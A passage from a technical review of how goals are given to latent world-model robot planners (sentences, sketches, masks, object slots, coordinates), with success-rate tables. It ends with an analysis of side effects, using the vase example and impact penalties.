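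When planning, LAGO predicts five sub-goals from the current frame, for $\rho$ = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, and it predicts them afresh at every planning step. The cross-entropy method then looks for actions that make this cost small:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda^k \left( -\tau \log \sum_{h=1}^{H} \exp\left( -\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\tilde z_h, z_k^{sg})}{\tau} \right) \right)$$

Here

- $K$ is the number of sub-goals and $z_k^{sg}$ is the $k$-th of them;
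- $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and $\tilde z_h$ is the latent state predicted for step $h$;
- MSE is the mean squared difference between two latent states;
- $\lambda$ is a number up to 1, and values below 1 give later sub-goals less weight;
- $\tau$, the temperature, controls how strictly only the closest approach to each sub-goal counts.

The term in large brackets is a soft minimum. Suppose a plan has three predicted states, at distances of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 from one of the sub-goals. With a small $\tau$ the term comes to about 0.2, so the plan gets credit for passing close to the sub-goal once. A plain sum would come to 1.7 and would pull every step of the plan towards every sub-goal, which is harmful when the route has to bend. Barbeau and colleagues tested both in Kingdom, a grid world with obstacles and with water squares that end the episode. The soft minimum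 with a small $\tau$ succeeded in 70% to 80% of attempts, while the plain sum never succeeded.

Barbeau and colleagues compared LAGO with four planners that received an image of the final state, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. They also tested an imitation policy that learned to copy the demonstrations from the same instructions and did no planning. In another variant, DINO-WM received ideal sub-goals, which were images rendered at equal intervals along the shortest path. The table gives the success rates.

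| Task | Best planner with a final goal image | LAGO | Imitation policy | DINO-WM with ideal sub-goal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, shortest distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two rooms, second-longest distance | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kingdom, middle distance | 15% | 84% | 30% | 88% |
| Moving a cube, shortest distance | 86% | 85% | 70% | 99% |
| Moving a cube, middle distance | 9% | 55% | 45% | 44% |
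| Moving a cube, longest distance | 0% | 11% | 40% | 9% |

A final goal image works about as well as LAGO over short distances but fails over longer ones. This failure is partly by design, because Barbeau and colleagues let every planner look only ten steps ahead so that a distant goal would give it little guidance.

These results are better evidence for using sub-goals than for stating goals in language. When LAGO predicted only the final state from the instruction, it failed in the two rooms and in Kingdom as badly as most of the planners given a final image. DINO-WM, which used no language, did about as well as LAGO once it had images of the intermediate stages. However, producing those images required a program that knew the shortest path, whereas LAGO produced its own sub-goals from a sentence. Generating good sub-goals is not trivial, since one of the planners given a final image also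 generated its own intermediate goals and managed only 16% at the longer two-room distance.

The instructions for the two rooms and the cube contained coordinates, as in "move the cube to position [0.425, -0.100]". Such an instruction is a geometric goal written as text, and it specifies one outcome. The instructions for Kingdom, such as "reach the left of the dragon", are closer to what a person would say.

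Barbeau and colleagues also tested scoring scenes directly by their similarity to the instruction. They used a version of the Perception Encoder, the type of model that had scored zero in the test by Li and colleagues. Planning with this score succeeded in 6% of attempts in Kingdom and in none on a set of tasks with a drawer, a window and a cube, even though the simulator supplied perfect predictions. LAGO, using its own imperfect predictions, succeeded in 97% and 55% of attempts on the same tasks. Two groups have now found that a general-purpose match between images and captions is too crude for a planning objective.

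### A sentence in place of the goal image

LAGO trains its language mode together with its world model. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change, leaving a trained world model as it is and replacing the source of the latent goal. Its experiment is the cleanest comparison so far between language goals and image goals, because both were tested with the same scenes, world model and search.

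The simulated test, SLIM, shows a flat arena from above. The agent controls a disc, the pusher, and has to move it to a coloured zone or use it to push a small coloured object there. The world model is LeWorldModel with an extra training loss. Without that loss, the encoder lost track of the pusher and the objects.

The added part is a language-goal head with 1.1 million parameters. It takes the current latent state $z_t$, the encoder's output for each patch of the frame, and an embedding $e$ of the goal sentence from a frozen text model. Its output takes the place of the encoded goal image in the planning cost:

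$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \lVert \hat z_{t+k} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad z_{\text{goal}} = h(z_t, e)$$

where $h$ is the head and $\hat z_{t+k}$ is the latent state predicted for $k$ steps ahead. Strohm and colleagues trained the head on 40,000 simulated scenes. Each scene comes as six frames along a push, with a sentence for each stage, and the head learned to predict the latent state of the next stage from the current frame and the next stage's sentence.

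The planner then received four kinds of goal. The stages of a push were the pusher in position behind the object, the object halfway to the zone, and the object in the zone.

| Goal given to the planner | Moving the pusher to a zone | Medium pushing | Hard pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Final sentence | 84% | 4% | 4% |
| One image per stage | 99% | 62% | 55% |
| One sentence per stage | 82% | 25% | 25% |

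On a fourth, harder level, no method succeeded in more than 2% of trials. Success on the medium level is weak evidence of goal-directed pushing, because moving in one fixed direction, chosen in hindsight, solves 20% of that level, though none of the hard one.

The head clearly uses the words. When Strohm and colleagues removed the information from the sentence, the head succeeded in 1 of 400 trials. They also swapped the two zones, putting a decoy of the wrong colour where the target would normally be. In all 300 of these trials, the pusher ended up closer to the zone the sentence described than to the decoy.

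The agent mostly failed at pushing tasks when a single sentence gave the goal. The test should have favoured language, because a push counted as a success if the object ended up near the zone, wherever the pusher was. The final image also showed the pusher in a particular place, which the task didn't require, yet it worked far better than the sentence. A similar head that received the goal image instead of the sentence did as well as the planner given the image directly, so the training method did not cause the failures. Strohm and colleagues attribute the gap to turning a sentence that fits many scenes into a single latent goal.

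The planner did as well on average with one sentence per stage as it did with the final image, which supports the claim that dividing a job in words is useful. But the user supplies part of the plan, since "Position the pusher behind the red object, aligned with the green zone" describes how to push as well as what to achieve. Images of the same stages worked more than twice as well as the sentences. Words were less accurate than pictures in every like-for-like comparison here. Their advantage is that a user can write them even when nobody could have photographed the three stages.

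The planner can move to the next stage without a person choosing when. Strohm and colleagues first changed the goal sentence every seven steps. Changing it when the latent distance to the current stage had shrunk to a tenth of its original value, or had stopped shrinking, worked about as well.

### Unfamiliar wording

People's requests rarely match the wording of a training set. On SLIM, the head kept 92% of its success with a single goal sentence when Strohm and colleagues reworded the sentences in familiar vocabulary. With nouns not seen in training, it kept 84%, nearly all of it from moving the pusher. Staged pushing fell much more with new nouns, from 25% to 9% on the medium level and to 6% on the hard one.

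Barbeau and colleagues measured the same weakness in LAGO's predicted goals, using 18 instructions from a set of simulated household tasks and 289 rewordings of them. A predicted final state counted as correct if, out of about nine possible outcomes, it lay closest to the task's real outcome. Guessing would succeed about 12% of the time. LAGO's predictions were always correct with the original instructions, but only 57% were correct with the most distant rewordings, such as "lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner" for putting a moka pot on the stove.

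Adding 310,000 video clips from other robot datasets to LAGO's training, with instructions but without the recorded actions, raised accuracy on the most distant rewordings to 76%, and to 87% in a model four times as large. The test covered only the predicted goal, so it doesn't show whether a robot would have reached it. But the result suggests that a planner can learn vocabulary from robot videos and their instructions, without data on the robot's actions.

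## The case for partial goals: sketches, masks, objects and paths

The kitchen's owner may want a goal that is more exact than a sentence but less complete than a photograph. She could draw the milk on the top shelf of the fridge and leave out the towel and the apples. The drawing would be a partial goal, which fixes some features of the end state and leaves the rest free.

Let $g(s)$ stand for the features of a state $s$ that she cares about, such as the position of the milk, and $c$ for the values she wants. The end states that fit her goal are then

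$$A = \{\, s : g(s) = c \,\}$$

With a photograph, $g$ covers the whole visible scene. If $g$ covers less, $A$ contains more states, and adding states to a set can't make the nearest one further away. Leaving out the apples and the towel therefore can't make the task harder in principle, and it saves the robot some pointless work. The drawing can still show which shelf, so the owner keeps the precision of a picture where she wants it, without having to stage the result first.

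For a partial goal to work, the user needs an easy way to mark the features that matter, and the agent has to leave the others free instead of guessing them. Researchers have found several good ways to mark features, but leaving the rest free is harder for a planner that minimises the distance to a single latent goal.

### A drawing of the finished scene

Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, trained a robot to work from line drawings. They began with RT-1, an earlier policy that turns camera images and written instructions into actions, and with its roughly 80,000 demonstrations of office and kitchen tasks. The demonstrations came with instructions but no drawings, so the researchers produced the drawings as follows:

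1. They drew the final frames of 500 demonstrations by hand, using black lines for the countertop, the drawers and the relevant objects. They left out the robot arm.
2. With these examples they fine-tuned a network that turns a photograph into a line drawing.
3. The network drew the last frame of every demonstration, and each drawing became the goal for its demonstration. This is hindsight relabelling with a drawing in place of the final image.
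4. They trained a policy to imitate the demonstrated actions, given the drawing and the recent camera frames. Some of the training goals were coloured drawings, edge-detected images or plain photographs, so that the policy would accept different amounts of detail.

RT-Sketch is a robot policy that takes sketches as goals. It has no world model and does not plan, but it allows a direct comparison between sketches and photographs, because Sundaresan and colleagues also trained RT-Goal-Image, which takes photographs as goals, with the same architecture and demonstrations. They tested the policies on a real robot with six skills, such as opening a drawer or moving one object near another, and asked 62 people to rate videos of the results from 1 to 7. On five skills, RT-Sketch did about as well as RT-1 and RT-Goal-Image. The exception was standing a can or bottle upright, where RT-Sketch and RT-Goal-Image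 both tended to put the object in the right place and stop without turning it.

Drawings had a clear advantage when the researchers added five to nine unrelated objects to the scene. Ratings for RT-Sketch were 1.63 times those for RT-Goal-Image on spatial alignment and 1.5 times on semantic alignment (whether the robot did the task described). Ratios on a scale that starts at 1 are hard to interpret, but RT-Sketch also left objects closer to their intended positions in the image and less often kept retrying to the point where it risked undoing its own work.

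| Test | Policy | Position error (pixels) | Trials with excessive retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects present | RT-Sketch | 4.8 | 13% |
| Unrelated objects present | RT-Goal-Image | 8.0 | 67% |
| Ambiguous or unfamiliar instruction | RT-Sketch | 4.5 | 13% |
| Ambiguous or unfamiliar instruction | RT-1, with words | 8.0 | 40% |

The researchers reused recorded scenarios and added the unrelated objects afterwards, so the goal photograph was apparently out of date and showed bare counter where some of them now stood. RT-Goal-Image often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. The drawing didn't show the extra objects either, but RT-Sketch mostly ignored them, perhaps because its training drawings already left out much of each scene.

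The test with ambiguous instructions had 15 scenarios. In some, the instruction was to move an apple near "the orange" when there were several oranges. Others used wording that RT-1 had not learned, such as "move left apple near orange" or "complete the rainbow". RT-Sketch's ratings were 2.39 times RT-1's on semantic alignment and 2.79 times on spatial alignment. The scenarios with several oranges are fair evidence for using drawings as goals, since no robot could tell from the words alone which orange the person meant. But "left apple" is clear enough to a person, so scenarios with that kind of wording mainly exposed RT-1's limited vocabulary, and newer systems might handle them.

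Drawing a goal would also take more work in practice than it did in the experiment. For the line drawings, an annotator traced over a photograph of the finished scene, so somebody had already arranged and photographed the result. When the robot had to move one object near another, free-hand drawings made with the photograph alongside roughly doubled the position error, from 3.5 to 7.2 pixels. Sundaresan and colleagues suggest that users could trace over the robot's current camera view. This would help with the table edge and other things that don't move, but the user would still have to draw the moved object in its new place without a guide.

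An omission in a sketch can also mean two things. If the owner leaves the dirty dishes out of her sketch, she may not care about them, or she may want a clear counter. RT-Sketch assumes that people leave out only what is irrelevant to the task. That assumption suits a table with stray objects but would be wrong for tidying up.

### Masks that follow the object

Some tasks only require the person to pick out an object. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask, a black-and-white image with white pixels covering the target. The robot receives the mask as a fourth channel alongside the red, green and blue channels of its camera image. A detector draws a new mask at every time step, so the white region moves and grows as the robot approaches. The detector can be a simple colour filter or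 a pretrained network such as Grounding DINO, which can find kinds of object it was not specifically trained to detect.

The mask can also supply the reward from which the agent learns. If $R'$ is the fraction of the frame that the mask covers, the reward is

$$R^{\text{mask}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10R'}} - 1$$

A target that covers 5% of the frame gives a reward of about 0.24, and one that covers 20% gives about 0.76. The reward rises fastest when coverage is near zero, so the agent gets a useful signal even when the object is far away and small. The reward can be computed without measuring the object's 3D position.

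A mask shows where the target is without showing what it is. An apple and a doughnut both become white blobs, so what the agent learns about reaching one should carry over to the other. Shahriar and colleagues trained agents with 15 everyday objects and held back five others for testing. They report 99% success at reaching both familiar and new objects with two types of robot arm. They also found that agents given photographs or text embeddings as goals generalised less well to new targets.

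This is strong evidence that masks work for pointing to an object, but reaching suits them especially well because the goal involves nothing else in the scene and the end state hardly needs describing. To have the mug put in the cupboard, the owner would also have to mark the destination, as users of Finn and Levine's planner did. The reward based on mask size also assumes a camera mounted on the robot. With a fixed camera, the mug could fill more of the frame by moving towards the lens. Like RT-Sketch, the system is a trained policy with no world model, so its results don't show how a planner would use a mask.

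### Objects in separate slots

A planner can leave an object out of its goal more easily if the latent state represents each object separately. In the patch-based latent states of V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM, an object is spread over whichever patches it covers. Object-centric models instead represent the scene as a small number of arrays called slots, each of which ideally describes one object.

The slots come from a procedure called slot attention, in which they compete for parts of the image. A fixed amount of attention for each part is divided among the slots, so a slot that takes most of the cup leaves little of it for the others. After a few rounds, one slot may describe the cup, another the arm and another the table. Nobody has to label the objects, although the division doesn't always match the one a person would make.

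*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) plans with such a model towards a goal image. An encoder turns the current frame and the goal image into slots, and the world model predicts how the slots will change. Slots have no fixed order, so the cup might be in the second slot of the prediction and the fourth slot of the goal. Before scoring the prediction, the planner therefore uses Hungarian matching to pair the predicted slots with the goal slots one to one, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance.

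With a weight $w_i$ added for each slot, the cost has the form

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \lVert \hat s_{\sigma(i)} - s^{g}_i \rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of slots, $s^g_i$ is the $i$-th slot of the goal, and $\hat s_{\sigma(i)}$ is the predicted slot paired with it. In Slot-MPC every weight is 1. The cup no longer counts for less because it covers fewer patches than the wall, but the arm, the towel and the background all still contribute. Slot-MPC is thus organised by object without being partial. Its latent state is about 99% smaller than DINO-WM's, which makes planning faster, and Spieler and colleagues report that it also did better than models without slots on simulated manipulation tasks.

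Setting some of the weights to zero produces a partial goal. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (Goswami, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) does this in its WorldDP system, whose cost function leaves out the slots for the robot and the background. The arm can finish anywhere, whereas with pixel costs, matching its pose took priority over moving the object. During training, the model tended to merge small cubes with the robot or the background, so Goswami and colleagues used a segmentation network to show it which patches belonged to which object.

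WorldDP plans for one object at a time. Its world model searches for a series of sub-goals that bring the chosen object closer to its place in the goal image, and a second network, trained on recorded motions, carries them out. The planning objective also includes a term for whether the robot is predicted to touch the right object. After dealing with one object, the system takes a new image and plans for the next.

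The most informative result compares WorldDP's planning objective with one that covers the whole image. The table shows how often the planner put at least one, at least two or all three cubes in place in a simulated task.

| Planning cost | At least one cube | At least two cubes | All three cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 74% | 26% | 3% |
| Objects only | 93% | 71% | 29% |

Some cubes started near their targets, which raises the figures for a single cube. The object cost also lets the system handle the cubes one at a time, which may explain part of the gain. On a task where the robot had to unlock a drawer or window by pressing a button and then move it, the two costs did about equally well, at 20% and 17%. With just one cube, a policy that imitated recordings did better than WorldDP, succeeding in 98% of trials compared with 71%.

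WorldDP can narrow the goal further without the user marking anything. On tasks where only one object changes, it compares the slots of the starting frame with those of the goal image, finds the object that differs most and includes only that object in the cost. Goswami and colleagues suggest extending this to scenes with a varying number of objects by giving the model many slots and attending only to those that change most between start and goal.

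This works in their tests because the goal images differ from the starting scenes in exactly one intended way. In the kitchen, the towel and the bowl of apples have changed too, so a planner that focuses on the largest changes might start with the towel. It would also drop from the cost any objects that already match the photograph, such as the plates on the rack. Dropping them barely changes the cost at first, but the planner is then no longer penalised for disturbing them. The method focuses the planner on fewer objects, but it doesn't distinguish changes the owner wants from ones she doesn't care about. She could make that distinction herself by selecting the milk and the mug on a screen, provided that the slots correspond to objects she recognises.

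### Drawing the motion

A person can also show how the robot should move and leave the final scene mostly unspecified. RT-Trajectory, by Gu and colleagues, is the best-known early example. As Sundaresan and colleagues describe it, the user draws a two-dimensional path over the camera image and the robot follows it. They call this approach motion-centric and contrast it with their own scene-centric drawings. A path can specify things that no picture of the result can show, such as that the robot should carry the milk around the laptop and not over it.

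A path only implies the outcome. A line that ends inside the fridge doesn't by itself show whether the robot should let go of the carton. The route may also stop working if somebody moves a chair into the way, whereas a planner whose goal is an end state could look for another route.

*Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-drawn paths only for training, so the trained robot does not have to follow the drawn line. One network turns the drawings into three-dimensional paths, which the robot follows to collect its first demonstrations. A policy learns to imitate these and then improves by trial and error with a reward. It reached about 96% of the performance of a system that learned from remote-control demonstrations, and did far better than trial and error alone. Drawing makes demonstrations easier to collect, but the reward still determines what counts as success, so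 the sketch does not replace a goal.

Waypoints are a looser way to direct a motion. In *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026), Wang, Darrell and colleagues place coloured dots on a simulated human body's first-person view to show where its pelvis, head and two hands should be about two seconds later. A trained policy converts the dots into movements of all the joints, and a world model predicts what the body would then see. The user can leave out some dots. When given only a dot for the head, on the right of the view, the policy moved the body to the right and chose reasonable positions for the hands.

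Each dot marks a position to reach in the near future, so a set of dots is more like a small partial goal than a path. The dots worked much better than goal images. On average, showing the policy an image of the goal brought the joints only 1.3 centimetres closer to their intended positions than giving it no goal. In the version of the policy that used waypoints, the dots brought the joints 8.8 centimetres closer. This is probably because a camera at eye level rarely shows the body, so two very different poses can produce nearly the same image.

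Wang and colleagues also used waypoints for planning, but there a search chose the dots by comparing the predicted view with a goal image. Searching over waypoints cut the average joint error from 70 centimetres to 37, while searching over joint movements directly cut it only to 62. This shows that four dots are efficient to search over, since they need 8 numbers where each step of joint movement needs 48. How well people can direct a robot with the dots is less clear, because the only evidence is a few examples with dots placed by hand.

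Drawn guides could also let people check a robot's plan before it moves. In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), a model draws the guides itself as a step between reasoning and action. The paper's plans for future work include interfaces that let a person correct those drawings in real time.

### When several good outcomes become one bad target

The planners described earlier in this report need a complete latent goal, so if the owner specifies only where the milk goes, some network has to supply the rest of the scene. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz, 2026) examines this step more closely than the other work on partial goals. Its world models take in point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that a laser scanner produces, and its goals are coordinates. In OGB-Cube, a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, the goal is just the cube's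 three coordinates, but the latent state has 192 numbers that describe the whole scene, including the arm.

A small network $m$ fills the gap. Oberweger and colleagues took pairs of frames from the same recording, up to 25 steps apart, and trained the network to predict the latent state of the later frame from the cube's position in it. In one version the network also received the latent state of the earlier frame. The loss was the squared error

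$$\lVert m(c, z_t) - z_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the target position, $z_t$ is the current latent state and $z_{t+k}$ is the latent state $k$ steps later.

The trouble comes from the squared error. Suppose that the same goal led to the latent state $z_1$ in a share $p$ of the training examples and to $z_2$ in the rest. The average loss for a prediction $m$ is

$$p\,\lVert m - z_1\rVert^2 + (1-p)\,\lVert m - z_2\rVert^2$$

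Setting its derivative to zero gives $m = p\,z_1 + (1-p)\,z_2$. The best prediction under this loss is therefore the weighted average of the valid end states, even if that average is not itself valid.

For example, suppose a planner's latent state has two numbers, the positions of a cube and a gripper along a line, in centimetres. The cube should end up at 30. In half of the recordings the gripper finished at 10 and in the other half at 50, so $(30, 10)$ and $(30, 50)$ are both good results. Their midpoint, $(30, 30)$, matches no real scene because it puts the gripper and the cube in the same place.

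The planner will still get as close to the latent goal as it can. Suppose the centres of the gripper and the cube can't be less than 8 centimetres apart. Each of the two good results is at a distance of 20 from the latent goal. If the gripper stands at 22, next to a correctly placed cube, the distance is 8. But if the gripper pushes the cube to 34 and stops at 26, the distance falls to about 5.7. The planner would choose this last state over every state that satisfies the person's goal, even though it leaves the cube 4 centimetres from where the person wanted it.

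The same argument applies to real latent spaces. The latent states of actual scenes form a thin, curved surface within the 192-dimensional space, and the average of two points on a curved surface usually lies off it. Oberweger and colleagues point out that nothing in the training prevents this. LeWorldModel's bell-curve penalty shapes the overall spread of latent states but doesn't ensure that the points between them correspond to real scenes. Averaging can therefore produce a latent goal that no state satisfies, even though the person's request was easy to satisfy. A network that turns a sentence into a single latent goal, like the one Strohm and colleagues trained, faces the same problem.

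The current latent state $z_t$ reduces the ambiguity. If the gripper is at 12 now, it is more likely to be near 10 than near 50 a moment later, so the network averages over a narrower range of outcomes. Features that don't change, such as the tabletop, can carry over. Oberweger and colleagues also tried a network that draws one plausible latent state at random instead of predicting the average. The results table gives success rates on OGB-Cube for two of their world models. Point-LeWM is a version of LeWorldModel for point clouds. Point-Delta-JEPA has a different training objective, which requires a second network to recover the robot's actions from the change in latent state.

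| Source of the latent goal | Point-Delta-JEPA | Point-LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Average, from the cube's position only | 72.0% | 65.2% |
| Average, from the position and the current state | 82.4% | 66.0% |
| Random draw, from the position only | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| Random draw, from the position and the current state | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| Scan of the actual goal scene | 84.2% | 65.4% |

For Point-Delta-JEPA, adding the current state to the averaging network recovered about 10 points, which closed most of the gap to a scan of the real goal scene. Point-LeWM gained almost nothing, but for that model the cube's position alone already worked as well as the scan. Random actions solve 46% of the task, so the useful range is narrower than 0 to 100%, and the figures vary by several points between repeated runs.

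Averaging therefore did only moderate harm here, but the test was mild. The coordinates left only the arm unspecified, and it could not move far in 25 steps. In the other three tasks, the coordinates specified everything that could move, and leaving out the current state made no real difference. A request about the milk in a real kitchen would leave far more unspecified, and the current state would be less useful for predicting how the kitchen will look ten minutes later.

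Sampling a random end state avoids impossible averages but brings back some of the over-specification, because the planner then aims for one particular arm pose when the person would have accepted any. Oberweger and colleagues note that rendering a scan of the imagined result has the same drawback, since somebody has to choose an arm pose before rendering the scene.

A planner could avoid the problem by not requiring a complete latent goal. WorldDP comes close to this by dropping the arm's slot from the cost. In a latent state without slots, a separate readout could extract the cube's position from each predicted state, and the cost could compare only that position with the target. The latent states contain this information, since the simple linear readouts that Oberweger and colleagues trained to inspect their models accounted for at least 94% of the variation in the positions they tested.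 Such a readout needs training examples with known positions, as does the network that fills in latent goals. It would also have to stay accurate on predicted states, because a planner searching for the lowest cost may find states that the readout gets wrong.

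## Side effects and means that an end-state picture leaves open

If a goal leaves out an object, the planner doesn't have to match it, but the goal also doesn't penalize breaking it. A goal photograph of the whole scene offers some protection, because a visibly broken object makes the final frame match less well. The amount of protection depends on which predicted frames the planning objective includes and how far ahead the planner predicts.

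### A vase on the direct route

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates side effects with an agent that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its path. A robot could face the same problem on a grid with two rows of four squares, numbered from (0,0) to (3,1). It starts at (0,0), the goal is (3,0), and the vase is at (1,0). The robot has five steps, and in each it can stay put or move one square left, right, up or down. It breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square.

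Suppose the latent state contains only the robot's position, and the distance is the squared straight-line distance to the goal.

| Step | Direct route | Squared distance | Detour | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0), breaking the vase | 4 | (0,1) | 10 |
| 2 | (2,0) | 1 | (1,1) | 5 |
| 3 | (3,0) | 0 | (2,1) | 2 |
| 4 | (3,0), waiting | 0 | (3,1) | 1 |
| 5 | (3,0), waiting | 0 | (3,0) | 0 |
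| Sum | | 5 | | 18 |

A terminal cost, as in V-JEPA 2-AC and the planner of Mylonas and Spyropoulos, uses only the last predicted state, so both routes get a cost of 0. With any encoder and any measure of distance, two plans that end in the same latent state get the same cost, whatever happened on the way.

Of the 23 sequences of moves that leave the robot on the goal square after five steps, 21 go through the vase. A planner that picked one at random would break it about nine times out of ten.

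Other planners add up the distance at every step. Lanji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UniJEPA*, minimise

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert \hat z_h - z^g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_h$ is the latent state predicted for step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps and $z^g$ is the latent goal. On the grid this gives 5 for the direct route and 18 for the detour, so the planner now has a definite reason to break the vase. The sum makes every step away from the goal expensive, and it penalises caution for the same reason. A robot that took the direct route but paused for a step after each of its first two moves would score 10 instead of 5.

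Now suppose the camera can see the vase, the goal image shows it whole, and the broken pieces add an amount $v$ to the squared distance in every frame from the collision onwards. Under the terminal cost, the detour has the lower cost for any $v$ above 0. Under the summed cost, the direct route totals $5 + 5v$, so the detour has the lower cost only if $v$ is above 2.6, or above 3.25 if the damage first shows in the frame after the collision. The broken vase would therefore have to add more than two and a half times as much to the squared distance as standing one square from the goal, which adds 1.

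*Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) defines the cost as a sum over any chosen window of steps, so the terminal cost and the full sum are the two ends of a range. In the grid example, $v$ has to exceed 0.5 if the window covers the last two steps, 1 if it covers the last three, and 1.75 if it covers the last four. The threshold rises because each earlier frame added to the window makes the detour look worse.

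The terminal cost seems safer only if the planner looks all the way to the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one action ahead in its robot trials. A robot on the grid with that horizon compares three options: breaking the vase, at a cost of $4 + v$; standing still, at 9; and stepping up to (0,1), at 10. It never takes the detour, because its first step leads away from the goal. With a longer horizon and replanning after each step, the thresholds are as follows.

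| Steps the planner looks ahead | What the robot does under a terminal cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the vase if $v$ is below 5, otherwise stands still |
| 2 | Takes the detour if $v$ is above 4 |
| 3 | Takes the detour if $v$ is above 2 |
| 4 | Takes the detour if $v$ is above 1 |
| 5 | Takes the detour if $v$ is above 0 |

Even the last row assumes that the two final frames match the goal equally well in every other respect, which they won't with a real camera. If the arm stops slightly further from its pictured position after the detour, and this adds 0.3 to the cost, the vase has to add more than 0.3 to the direct route's cost for the detour to be preferred.

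### What a picture of the whole scene protects

This example shows one advantage of goal images. If the kitchen's owner photographs the whole room, the goal includes the vase and everything else in view, even if she would never think to mention them. An instruction to go to the far end of the counter doesn't mention the vase. A partial goal that selects only the milk and the mug gives every other object a weight of zero, which is the same as setting $v$ to 0.

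The protection covers only what the final frame shows. If the vase stands behind the sofa or in the hallway, the robot can break it without raising the cost. The robot can also cause damage and then restore the scene's appearance. Suppose it unplugs the freezer to use the socket and plugs it back in after the food has thawed. The kitchen then looks exactly as it did in the photograph. Summing the cost over every step would penalize the loose plug, if the camera could see it, but not the thawed food.

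A full-scene goal also penalizes harmless changes. If the owner's daughter puts her school bag on the counter, the bag counts as a difference from the goal image, just as a broken vase would. The robot can't mend the vase, but it can move the bag, and probably will. Because the photograph doesn't show which changes are harmless, the owner can't reduce the weight on the rest of the scene without also weakening the protection for the vase.

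### Impact penalties

AI safety researchers had proposed remedies for the vase problem before JEPA planners existed. One is an impact penalty, an extra term in the objective that penalizes the agent for changing the world more than the task requires. The designer chooses a baseline, such as the starting state or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and the penalty measures how far the agent has moved the world from it.

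The simplest version is a state-distance penalty, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed in a 2016 paper. It penalises the difference between the present state and a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to undo changes that other people make, so the paper suggested comparing the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had stayed passive. A full-scene goal image acts much like a state-distance penalty with the image as its baseline, so it also gives the agent a reason to undo other people's changes, as in the school bag example.

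State distance also measures the size of a change and not the harm. Moving a sofa could count for more than breaking a vase. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018 to deal with this. It penalises the agent for losing the ability to reach states that it could have reached from the baseline:

$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t, s) - R(s_t, s),\ 0\big)$$

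Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x, s)$ measures how easily the agent can reach $s$ from $x$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the agent can reach $s$ and 0 if it can't.

The vase grid has 15 states. The vase is whole in seven of them, since the robot can then stand on any square except the vase's, and broken in the other eight. Once the vase is broken, the robot can never again reach the seven states where it is whole, so the penalty is 7/15, or about 0.47. The detour carries no penalty because the robot could always walk back. Moving a sofa would also carry no penalty, as long as the robot could return it.

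In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues framed a similar idea in terms of future tasks. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do whatever a person might ask for next, such as bringing flowers in the vase. This reward covers only tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing, so it has no incentive to stop people from eating the food or using things up. Neither version depends on whether anyone wants the object, though a vase that has survived in a busy kitchen is some evidence that people walk around it.

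These penalties were developed in small grid worlds where a program could list every state. In 2020, Alex Turner and colleagues applied a related penalty in a larger game, SafeLife, and computed it from the output of a learned encoder, but their agent was a trained policy that did no planning. A brief search found no test of an impact penalty on a planner with a latent world model.

State distance would be the easiest one to add. The planner could run its world model once with the robot standing still, call the result $\hat z_T^{\text{still}}$, and penalise departures from it with a weight $\beta$. With squared distances, however, the sum simplifies:

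$$\lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert \hat z_T - \hat z_T^{\text{still}} \rVert^2 = (1+\beta) \left\lVert \hat z_T - \frac{z_g + \beta \hat z_T^{\text{still}}}{1+\beta} \right\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary terminal cost whose target lies between the goal and the untouched scene. If a cup starts at position 10, the goal is position 30 and $\beta$ is 1, the planner will aim for position 20. This penalty adds no information about the route, and it makes the robot complete only part of the task.

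It would make more sense in a planner with a separate slot for each object. The cost could compare the milk and the mug with their places in the goal, and every other object with where it would be if the robot stood still:

$$J = \sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat s_i - s_i^g \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i \notin M} \lVert \hat s_i - \hat s_i^{\text{still}} \rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the set of objects that the owner selected and the robot's own slot appears in neither sum. The two sums no longer pull the same object towards different places. Because the planner starts each new plan from the current camera frame, the school bag would become part of the baseline as soon as it appeared, and the robot would leave it alone. This could give partial goals the protection they lack, for objects that the camera can see and the model keeps in separate slots, but it would need testing.

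Penalties based on reachability or future tasks would be harder to add, because the planner would have to estimate what the robot could still achieve after each plan. It could do this by searching for a route to each of a sample of other goals. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to choose one action, so even one such search for each of 100 goals would take about 27 minutes per candidate plan. A faster model or a network trained to estimate reachability could shorten this, but errors in the estimate would make the penalty less accurate.

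### Checking a plan against fixed constraints

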